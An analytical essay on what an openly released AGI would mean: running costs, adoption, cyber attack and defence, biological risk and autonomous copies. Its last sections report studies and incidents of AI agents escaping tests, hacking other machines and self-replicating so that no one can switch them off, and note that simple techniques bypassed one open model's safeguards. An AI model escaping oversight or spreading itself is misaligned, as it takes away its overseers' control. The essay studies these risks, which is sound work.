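A patient user could leave Kimi K3's weights on a drive and read them into memory as needed. According to Moonshot's description, the model uses 104 billion weights for each token, which take up 52 gigabytes. A fast consumer drive reads about 7 gigabytes a second, so each token would take over seven seconds and a 1,000-token answer about two hours. An agent working through a long task can easily use a million tokens, which would take 86 days. Keeping the most-used weights in memory would speed this up, but doing the work by hand would still be quicker for most jobs.

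### Making a large model easier to run

Kimi K3 has a mixture-of-experts design, which makes it much faster than it would be if it used all its weights for every token. Most of the weights are in separate groups, called experts, and the model uses only 16 of the 896 experts for each token. It therefore does about 27 times less arithmetic than a model of the same size that used all its weights. The design doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the next token may use different experts.

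Compression reduces the memory a model needs: Kimi K3 needs ten H200s with 4-bit weights, but would need 40 with 16-bit weights. Rounding weights to 4 bits normally reduces accuracy somewhat, so Moonshot used 4-bit weights in the later stages of training to let the model adjust to them. If an AGI's developer didn't compress the model, other people probably would. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that three groups that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads from Hugging Face.

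Users can also rent chips from companies such as Vast.ai, which suggests a server with eight Nvidia B300s for Kimi K3. At an illustrative price of $5 per chip per hour, the server would cost $40 an hour, or about $350,000 a year if it ran continuously. A medium-sized company could afford that and share the server among its staff.

Most people would buy tokens from a company that hosted the model. RedMonk puts the cost of using Kimi K3 at roughly half that of Opus 4.8 and a third that of Fable 5. So almost anyone with a bank card could use an open AGI of that size, although only organisations and wealthy enthusiasts could run it on machines they controlled.

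### How fast models are shrinking

An AGI that needed a data centre when it came out might not need one for long. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* describes an analysis of 51 open models. From February 2023 to April 2025, the number of weights needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 3.5 months. If the first AGI had *N* weights, the number needed *t* months later would be

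*N* × 2^(−*t*/3.5)

A powerful laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold roughly 50 billion weights at 4 bits each. Kimi K3 has 56 times as many, so an AGI of its size would have to halve in size 5.8 times to fit on the laptop, which would take about 20 months.

The published file itself wouldn't shrink this much. Somebody would have to train a smaller model that was just as good, perhaps by distilling the AGI. Having the weights would make that easier, since nobody could cut off a user who asked the AGI millions of questions.

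There is also good evidence that some of a model's knowledge can't be compressed in this way. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure, such as the year a little-known institution was founded. Across 100 open models, newer ones scored hardly any higher than older ones of the same size. The estimated improvement was a tenth of what the Densing Law predicts and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

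Li's explanation is that better training can fit reasoning into fewer weights because reasoning is a procedure, while arbitrary facts have to be stored. Earlier research puts the limit at roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per weight, so a 50-billion-weight model could hold at most about 25 gigabytes of facts. An AGI on a laptop might therefore reason like an expert but know much less, and would have to look things up. This would be a small handicap in legal work with a good legal database. It would matter more in research, where a useful idea can come from remembering something that nobody thought to search for.

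Tests of models on personal computers also suggest a lag of a year or two. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics chip costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applies to small models, the lag would be about one to two years.

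*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) used about a million questions to test more than 20 models that can run on local hardware. The best local models of 2023 could handle 23.2% of the questions, and those of 2025 could handle 71.3%. The figure rose to 88.7% when the researchers chose the best local model for each question, but a real user wouldn't know in advance which one to choose. Because each question needed only a single reply, the results are good evidence about whether people need a data centre to get help with an essay or a physics problem, but much weaker evidence about whether a laptop could run a system that does an engineer's job.

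### How people use open models now

OpenRouter is a service that lets developers send requests to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed its records of over 100 trillion tokens, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. By the end of that period, open models were handling about a third of the tokens.

Roleplay, including interactive stories, games and adult content, made up about 52% of the use of open models, and programming another 15% to 20%. Aubakirova and colleagues think roleplayers prefer open models partly because they have fewer content filters. These shares are approximate because they come from software that labelled about 0.25% of prompts, starting in mid-2025. They are also a poor guide to how people would use an AGI, because people choose models for what they are good at. Chinese open models included some of the best at coding,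 and programming and technology had already overtaken roleplay in their use, by 39% to 33%.

Later figures from OpenRouter are much higher. Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, puts open models at 69.1% of tokens in a more recent snapshot. RedMonk cites a report that Chinese open models rose from 4.5% of businesses' tokens on the platform in early 2025 to 63% by about August 2026.

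But OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare and switch between models. A bank that contracts directly with OpenAI doesn't show up in its data. Longpre and colleagues consider the platform's figures skewed and cite an estimate from other research that closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. That estimate predates the strongest open models, so the true share today is probably between it and OpenRouter's figure.

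Businesses seem to have become more interested as open models became good enough for paid work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used DeepSeek's R1, the open model that alarmed investors in January 2025, for anything economically valuable, but they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that produced most of Anthropic's growth. The claim about R1 is surely exaggerated, since DeepSeek's models handled more tokens on OpenRouter than any other open family in the year to November 2025. Still, if businesses adopt open models because they are useful for paid work, they would probably adopt an open AGI faster than any earlier open model.

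Longpre and colleagues studied 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. In 2025 the mean size of a downloaded model was 20.8 billion weights, but the median was only 406 million, small enough to run on a phone. Only about a fifth of that year's downloads were of models that generate text, and many of the rest were of models that make images or sort documents. So most use of open models today is nothing like running an AGI, and a small group of well-equipped users runs the large ones.

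Download counts also don't measure how much a model is used, since one copy might serve a hosting company's million customers and a student might download another and never run it. The Hugging Face data leaves out torrents, other sites and copies that people pass to each other.

Governments also use open models. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of an index of national AI projects, counts 50 government-backed language-model projects outside the United States and China as of January 2026. Of the 40 that disclose how they are building their models, 23 start from an existing open model at least some of the time. Llama is the most common choice, and projects in Chile, Greece and Indonesia use it. The United Arab Emirates built its K2-Think model on Alibaba's Qwen. The index counts every project equally, regardless of how many people use its model.

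None of these sources cover models that people run privately on their own computers. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that their data therefore miss much of the use of small models, and that total use of small models may have grown even while their share on OpenRouter fell. After the release of an AGI, the missing users would include hospitals protecting patient records and people planning crimes, so the data would be weakest on the uses of most interest to governments.

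### Why access might not be enough

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, even if the technology improves quickly. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from building useful products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. An open release would speed up product building, but would do less to speed up changes in how people work, the step they think limits the whole process.

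Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about 40 years later, after owners had redesigned their buildings around many small motors, reorganised production and retrained their workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest change in work where mistakes are dangerous. Their example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to test a new system at length on their own patients. In a companion essay, *AGI Is Not a Milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no particular level of ability would bring sudden economic effects.

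Some of the evidence on open models fits this view. On OpenRouter, models that were 10% cheaper had only about 0.5% to 0.7% more use, so price doesn't seem to be what holds most users back. This compares different models, though, so it doesn't prove what would happen if one model became cheaper. Many national AI projects lack technical expertise and clear funding, according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on a June 2026 workshop, and open weights wouldn't supply the funding.

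Programming is the main counterexample. Its share of all tokens on OpenRouter, across open and closed models, rose from about 11% in early 2025 to over 50% by November. Developers also began using good new open models in real products within weeks of their release, because they can easily test the results and rarely need anyone's approval to try a new tool.

The most serious reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that an AGI could do much of the adapting itself. People had to redesign factories to use electric motors, whereas an AGI could read a company's documents, write the software to connect its old systems, train its staff and prepare its applications to regulators. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to become a "drop-in remote worker" that companies could take on much like a new employee, with far less reorganisation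 than earlier AI tools required.

How much difference this would make depends on how much of the delay is work an AGI can do. Suppose a hospital needs 24 months to adopt a new system. Half of that is software and training, and the other half is clinical trials and negotiations with regulators and unions. If an AGI did the first half ten times as fast, adoption would still take 13.2 months, and even an infinitely fast AGI couldn't get it below 12. Suppose a software company also needs 24 months, but only a tenth of its delay comes from waiting for other people. If an AGI did the rest ten times as fast, the company would finish in about four and a half months.

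So both sides could be right about different organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and schools, where much of the delay comes from checking that a change is safe and getting people to agree to it. It is weaker for new companies, which can organise around an AGI from the start and take customers from slower competitors. Such delays give little protection against criminals, who don't wait for regulators, although they would have to pay for the computing power an attack needs.

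### Who would gain first

Hosting companies would probably be the first to profit. AMD published its instructions for running Kimi K3 as the weights became available, and hosts already had suitable chips. But hosts would have to compete on price, since they would all be selling the same model. If there were enough chips, most of the benefit would soon pass to their customers.

There might not be enough AI chips for everyone who wanted to run an openly released AGI. If the AGI could do an expert's job, each hour of its work would be worth a great deal. The weights would be free, but companies could bid up the rent on chips until the rent came closer to the value of that work. The main winners would then be whoever already owned large data centres, including the laboratories that sell closed models.

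The shortage might ease fairly quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026. At that rate, it would be about 21 times as large after two years.

Among customers, small software companies and researchers would be in the best position. They already know how to use hosted models, do much of their work on computers and need few approvals. Larger firms have more money for chips, but they also have more old systems and more people who have to agree. Individuals could start just as early as the small companies by paying a host. They would gain most if the AGI had previously been unavailable or too expensive. If its developer was already selling cheap access, ordinary users might notice little difference at release apart from fewer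 refusals.

Some parts of a government would start using the AGI much sooner than others. An intelligence agency with its own data centre could run it in secret within days, while a benefits office might take years to buy a system that used it. Many governments would value a copy that no foreign company could switch off, even if they used it very little at first.

Poor countries without data centres could gain a great deal, but probably later than rich countries. A clinic with no specialists has more use for an AGI's expertise than a hospital that employs hundreds. But the clinic would need a reliable internet connection and would have to rent chips, mostly abroad, at the same price as companies in rich countries. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States has 75% of the world's computing capacity.

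Countries like these might get more from smaller models made with the AGI's help. Uganda already has a national project built on Qwen. A team there could rent enough chips to run the AGI for a few weeks and use it to train a small model in local languages. The small model wouldn't be an AGI, but a clinic could run it on an ordinary computer without a constant connection to a data centre.

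## Would attackers or defenders gain more?

A hospital and a criminal gang could download an open AGI on the same day, but they wouldn't gain equally from it. For cyberattacks, the nearest thing to a test came in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and build working attacks by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders. In late August, after a two-week delay, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which had similar abilities, for anyone to download. There has been no such test in biology, where defence is much slower.

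### How good open models are at hacking

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put the best open models four to seven months behind closed ones. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The institute used two kinds of test. The simpler kind had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. A data analyst with little knowledge of security could attempt some of them, while others normally need a specialist with over ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before it.

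In the harder test, a model had to carry out a 32-step attack on its own inside a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11, about the same as Opus 4.5, a closed model nearly seven months older. Two months earlier, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts, as Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

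The open models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attack run of 100 million tokens cost:

| Model | Cost of one run |
| --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 (closed) | about $85 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | about $46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | $1.19 |

These prices are for each attempt, and neither open model finished the attack. DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that is seven months older and was never among the best at hacking. But if a more capable open model broke into one in every hundred networks it tried, at $46 a try, each success would cost $4,600, which could make small companies worth attacking.

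Real networks are harder to attack than AISI's test networks, which had no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

### GLM-5.3 and Mythos

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 the following month and compared it with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic also restricts to vetted organisations. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's results for Reuters:

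| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding and confirming flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Turning known flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-building tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-building tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. This favours defenders a little, because a programmer can often fix a flaw without building an attack that uses it.

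The difference from the older Mythos Preview was much smaller. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's own tests of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), which discusses Anthropic's warning, gives 50 working attacks in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious people could do, but acknowledged that it could also help defenders.

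Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but evaluators who don't sell a rival model were also impressed. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Irregular gave the model 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

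Irregular also found a reason to distrust some scores for finding flaws. In one test, it planted flaws in open-source programs, and GLM-5.3 drew on its memory of the original code in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Remembering the code helps less with real flaws, because they are usually in the original too. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so this doesn't necessarily inflate the open model's score relative to theirs.

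Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, which was released only two months earlier. According to Axios, the company had the new model practise security tasks in controlled environments. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code. An open developer can therefore quickly shrink a lag of several months in one field by training for it. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* still places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on a combined index of hacking tests.

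### Attacks built from published repairs

When programmers fix a security flaw in open-source software, the corrected code often becomes public before users receive the update, so attackers can study the change to learn what was wrong. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this delay, known as the patch gap, in the Firefox browser.

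The model succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each came out. A real attacker could have copied files from the computer of anyone who opened a malicious web page. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, the fastest took 12 hours, and no provider blocked the work.

Getting to that point was more expensive. The researchers spent over $100,000 on Firefox, including preparation and early experiments. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome and failed, although they don't consider this strong evidence that a better-prepared attacker would fail too. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also depended on a second flaw that nobody had reported. Ament and colleagues told Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

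Ament and colleagues' result can be used to work out how much a faster model would help, though they make no claim about whether open models favour attackers overall. If a repair takes *R* days to reach users after it becomes public, and an attacker needs *A* days to turn it into an attack, users are vulnerable for *R* − *A* days. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* gives a median *R* of 19 days for the Firefox repairs it examined, and reports that businesses typically take many weeks or months to fix their software.

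| Software | *R* | Days vulnerable if *A* = 2 | Days vulnerable if *A* = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Browser whose repairs wait a week | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Firefox, median in Anthropic's study | 19 | 17 | 19 |
| Business software (illustrative) | 60 | 58 | 60 |

Even an AGI that could build the attack instantly would add only two days to the time a company is exposed, while a company that installed the fix in a week instead of 60 days would cut that time by 53 days. So for flaws that already have a fix, updating quickly now matters far more than the speed of the attacker's model.

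The calculation leaves out the number of attackers, which probably rises when work that once required an expert costs $1,000. It also leaves out flaws that only an attacker has found. Nobody is repairing those, and an AGI could be especially good at finding them.

### After the GLM-5.3 release

In October 2026, developers and researchers disclosed critical flaws in widely used software so quickly that people began calling the month "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) mentions flaws in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code, among them. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) also uses the name for a wave of reported security incidents. According to *The Hackening Has Begun* (Kedrosky, 2026), 5.2% of all the critical flaws ever reported by 24 October were reported that month, and roughly half were reported in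 2026.

The number of flaws attackers use is a better measure of harm than the number disclosed, because people usually disclose a flaw so that somebody will repair it. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate rose by about two-thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6. The 141 flaws are still well under 1% of those disclosed over the same months. Google attributed the increase mainly to attackers quickly exploiting flaws that were already public, which is the kind of attack Ament and colleagues tested.

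Google's count ends in August, and GLM-5.3's weights became public only at the end of that month, so exploitation had risen before most attackers could have downloaded the model. Earlier open models, closed models, or both may have contributed.

Defending against all this has been expensive even where no attacker succeeded. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the year's count of disclosed flaws passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to repair flaws that Mythos had found. Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration all suffered outages in November, and the paper cites reporting that hurried repairs may have caused them. Updating faster shortens the period of danger but leaves less time to check that the update works.

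### Whether open models were responsible

There is little public evidence that GLM-5.3 caused any of the year's serious attacks. Blanco found no serious attack that anyone had publicly attributed to the model by 6 October, over a month after its release. The timing of an attack doesn't prove much either. In August, attackers began exploiting a critical GitLab flaw about two days after its disclosure, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure*. GitLab had fixed the flaw on 17 August, before GLM-5.3's weights were available. If attackers had exploited it that quickly in September, many people would probably have blamed the open model.

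Several incidents have a known connection to closed models. In *Lessons from the hacks*, Lambert (2026) attributes the summer's run of cyberattacks to frontier models still in development. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers revealed cases of AI agents escaping from tests and breaking into outside systems.

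This doesn't mean that closed models are more dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic could examine their own records and tell the public what happened. Z.ai has no such records for copies of GLM-5.3 on criminals' own computers, so investigators would have to recover the attacker's machines, obtain a hosting company's logs or persuade somebody to confess. Spies also try to stay hidden, so a successful operation from September might not come to light for years.

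A sharp rise in attacks soon after an open release would suggest that the release contributed, but wouldn't prove it, because closed models were improving at the same time and defenders were publishing far more patches for attackers to study. The evidence from 2026 rules out an immediate, obvious catastrophe from GLM-5.3, but we can't tell from it how much ordinary crime and spying the model has assisted.

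### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

In early October, Lambert argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos openly in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of an existing trend rather than a sudden change. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos's ability and little seemed to have changed in the month since its release.

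Lambert was answering strong warnings. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Lambert thought these warnings were predictions that events could disprove, and that they were likely to be wrong.

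Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes another argument on Lambert's side. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI had publicly released GPT-5.5, which did about as well as Mythos Preview on several hacking tests. But GPT-5.5 was closed, so OpenAI could filter requests and ban accounts. Its release is better evidence of how well those controls work than of what would happen without them.

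A larger problem with Lambert's comparison between April and August is that by the time GLM-5.3 came out, developers had been repairing software with the help of models like Mythos Preview for nearly five months. While Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, its partners used it to find over 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. If Mythos had been open from the start, attackers would have had it while many of those flaws were still there to exploit. So the fairly quiet September might show that an open Mythos would have been tolerable, or that restricting it worked.

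At the end of October, after the wave of disclosures and the news that hackers might have stolen billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, Lambert returned to the claim. He didn't treat the Binance news as strong evidence, since cryptocurrency companies have a long history of thefts. He still largely stood by what he had written but was "nervous about it". He doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how everybody works with software. He also gave more credit to AI safety researchers who had predicted instability without predicting disaster.

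Lambert now thinks that technology companies are having to work much harder, but that public infrastructure mostly isn't failing. He also points out that an attack requires several things to go right. For instance, an attacker who can exploit Firefox must still get people to visit the malicious page. That is a fair reason to expect less damage than test scores suggest, but it depends on a human having to arrange those other steps, and an AGI could arrange many of them itself.

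### What defenders gained

After the July break-in by OpenAI's models, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack, the best-known case of an open model helping defenders. Commercial models had refused to do this, presumably because questions about a real attack look a lot like requests for help with one. Running GLM-5.2 in-house also meant no data had to go to another company.

*When guardrails go wrong*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls this a "clear example" of open models making defence easier. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thinks the systems that stopped one attack could stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang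 can.

Papadatos has the better argument about hospitals. Hugging Face had the computers to run a very large model and staff who knew how to use it, which most organisations under attack don't. The case does show that safeguards on closed models can hinder a defender during an attack. A developer could approve defenders in advance for a version that refuses less, as Anthropic does with Mythos. But an organisation that hadn't been approved would still need an open model, or would have to wait for permission while the attack continued.

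Open models can also make routine security work cheaper. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai used GLM-5.3 to search 269 software projects and found 2,436 flaws. Of these, 1,097 were of medium or high severity, and some were about 40 years old. The security company Semgrep reports in *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026) that the model detected flaws about as well as Opus 4.8 and was far cheaper to use. A cheap model that finds flaws this well would help volunteers who maintain important software with almost no budget.

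Once someone writes a good patch, everyone who uses the program can have it at almost no extra cost. Lambert expects the surge in newly discovered flaws to level off eventually, presumably as developers patch the ones that AI can find. If so, defenders of well-maintained software could end up safer than before. But old medical equipment and industrial controllers may never receive the patch, so a public list of their flaws can help attackers more than owners.

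### Why biology is different

The July industry letter on open weights argued that wide access to AI would help defenders. Dario Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the opposite seemed at least as likely, and gave biology as his main example. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. He does not treat this as established, and thinks testing should settle it.

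The difference in speed matters because infections can multiply while defenders prepare. Suppose 100 people are infected with a new virus and the number of infections doubles every five days. If nothing slowed the spread, there would be about 6,400 infections after 30 days and 26 million after 90. A vaccine ready in three months would be extraordinarily fast, but still too late for many people. A browser maker can send a fix to every user within days, but a government has to manufacture and transport each dose, then persuade somebody to take it.

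An AGI could probably speed up vaccine design, which is largely analysis, but it could do less to speed up safety trials, manufacturing and delivery. Governments can prepare some defences before an attack, such as stockpiling protective equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, and these would help even against a new virus. They would help most if they were in place before anyone released the AGI.

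The attacker also has slow, physical work to do. In a laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found that AI models from mid-2025 didn't help novices complete the core steps of building a virus. So successful biological attacks would probably be much rarer than cyberattacks. But a single one could do far more damage than thousands of stolen passwords, and defenders might not get a second chance.

### Tests of biological misuse

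Developers can measure part of this danger before they publish a model. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025, describes how researchers trained versions of gpt-oss for misuse before its release. For biology, they used tasks related to creating threats and let the model search the web. For hacking, they used security puzzles in which the model has to break into a practice system.

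The altered models still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's threshold for high risk in both fields.

This was a better test than asking the public version dangerous questions, because people who download weights can retrain them. But it is now 16 months old, and the comparison with o3 provides very little evidence about an AGI. It also measured performance on tests, not whether anybody could carry out an attack.

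Newer results on biology address a narrower question. The Next Web reports that SaferAI's 2026 evaluation placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. In July, CAISI found that the model answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested, but less often than other Chinese models.

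CAISI's biology test measured whether a model would answer and how detailed the answer was, not whether it was correct. A confident answer with a serious mistake could waste an attacker's time. CAISI also left the model's built-in safeguards in place, whereas OpenAI trained its model to be as dangerous as possible. The newer results therefore show that a strong open model will discuss dangerous biology, but not how much a determined group could do with it.

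A more informative test for an AGI would repeat OpenAI's deliberate misuse experiment on the AGI's actual weights, then measure how much the resulting model helped people with different levels of training, including experts who lack only one of the skills they need.

### Predictions that events could disprove

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a Belfer Center paper by Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and Juelich, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It sketches two hypothetical attacks and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first real one may occur. Arguments about AI and terrorism often can't be settled because nobody has said what would change their mind, and the predictions are meant to help with that.

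Predicting how an attack would come about is more useful than predicting only that something terrible will happen. If the prediction is wrong, investigators could discover the error and governments could move their defences elsewhere. But investigators can check a prediction about the first attack only after it has happened, which is too late to inform the decision to publish the model. A year without an attack could mean that the danger is small, that defences are working or that nobody capable has tried yet.

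In hacking, researchers can gather evidence about which side is gaining more before a catastrophe happens. If open models mainly help attackers, the number of flaws that attackers use should keep rising even as developers repair software faster, and small organisations should suffer more than large ones. If defenders gain more, attackers should find fewer usable flaws in well-maintained programs over the next few years. These trends would not show which model was used in any particular attack, but they would be better evidence of the balance between attackers and defenders than the number of flaws disclosed in one month.

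### What an AGI would change

On current evidence, an open AGI would probably help attackers more at first in cybersecurity, and then help defenders more wherever people can repair software quickly. Attackers' advantage might be short for a major browser but last many years in a hospital full of old equipment. In biology, attackers would probably gain more as long as making and distributing a defence takes months, even though far fewer people could mount a biological attack than a cyberattack.

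These judgements are based on models that still need a lot of human help. In AISI's simulated company, GLM-5.2 could do many of the individual tasks but couldn't sustain a long attack. A system that could plan for days, recover from mistakes and coordinate with copies of itself would remove that limit. One criminal could then run many attacks at once, paying mainly for computing power, without recruiting skilled accomplices who might make mistakes or go to the police.

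Defenders would also gain from this independence, perhaps more than they have gained from better flaw-finding, because they already know about more flaws than they have the labour to repair. An AGI could write the repairs, test them against a company's other software and install them overnight, which is much of the work Bank of America hired those contractors to do. But to get the full benefit, a company would have to let the AGI change important systems without waiting for a person to approve each step. That is riskier for a company than for an attacker, who needs nobody's approval and loses little if an attempt goes wrong.

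In biology, an AGI that could plan would help an attacker more than one that only answered questions, because it could organise the whole project and leave people only the physical work. It could also help scientists design a treatment, but they would still have to show that the treatment was safe and produce enough of it.

A developer could reduce the first wave of attacks by giving defenders the AGI early, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Five months was enough for those defenders to find thousands of flaws, but not to repair every affected machine. A head start of a few months would help much less against an engineered pandemic.

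## What would copies that act on their own do?

In the attacks described so far, a person chooses the target, even if AI does most of the work. An AGI could also keep going when nobody was directing it. A copy could pay its own way, improve its own software and pursue a goal for months without asking anyone what to do next. Aguirre's fear that such copies would displace people depends on several steps:

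1. Many owners run the AGI and give their copies different goals.
2. Owners who let their copies act without approval get more done, so competitors have to do the same or lose business.
3. Some copies keep themselves running without an owner, because somebody told them to or because surviving helps them reach their goal.
4. Those copies spread to so many computers that nobody can switch them all off.

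The first step hardly needs evidence, since much of the point of an open release is to let people choose what goals to give their copies, and some would choose survival. In *OpenLife*, Masumori (2026) argues for putting agents whose purpose is to maintain themselves into the real world, as research on artificial life. Masumori is cautious about publishing the code because people could misuse networked agents that modify themselves, but other people with a copy of an AGI might be less careful.

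### Staying alive without a developer

RepliBench, a set of tests from Britain's AI Security Institute, splits self-replication into smaller jobs, such as getting money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights, and installing them on a new machine. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded over 60% of the time. Models were good at getting money and computing power but struggled to install themselves and keep their access. The institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to do everything in sequence without anybody noticing.

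In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models to carry out the whole sequence on practice machines: break into another computer, copy a model onto it and start the copy. The best open model, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded 33% of the time, leaving out runs in which it refused. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 6% for a Claude model released nine months earlier. Both Claude models were copying an open model because they had no access to their own weights. In another experiment, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three more, across three continents, in under three hours, without anyone intervening after the first prompt.

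The targets were easy because each had one simple flaw and no working defences, and the researchers told the model where to find the flaw. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding poorly protected servers with chips powerful enough to run the model.

Small models might need much less hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic in which a model with 26 billion weights ran across 15 cheap Android TV boxes at 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes 43 minutes and a million-token job takes about a month. In a separate test, GLM-5.2 spread a model to all eight machines in a simulated network in four out of five trials.

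The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) quotes several objections, including one from Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. His objection has merit. The simulated devices required no login, and they were too small to run GLM-5.2, so it directed the copying from a separate server. The researchers themselves wrote that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, 2026).

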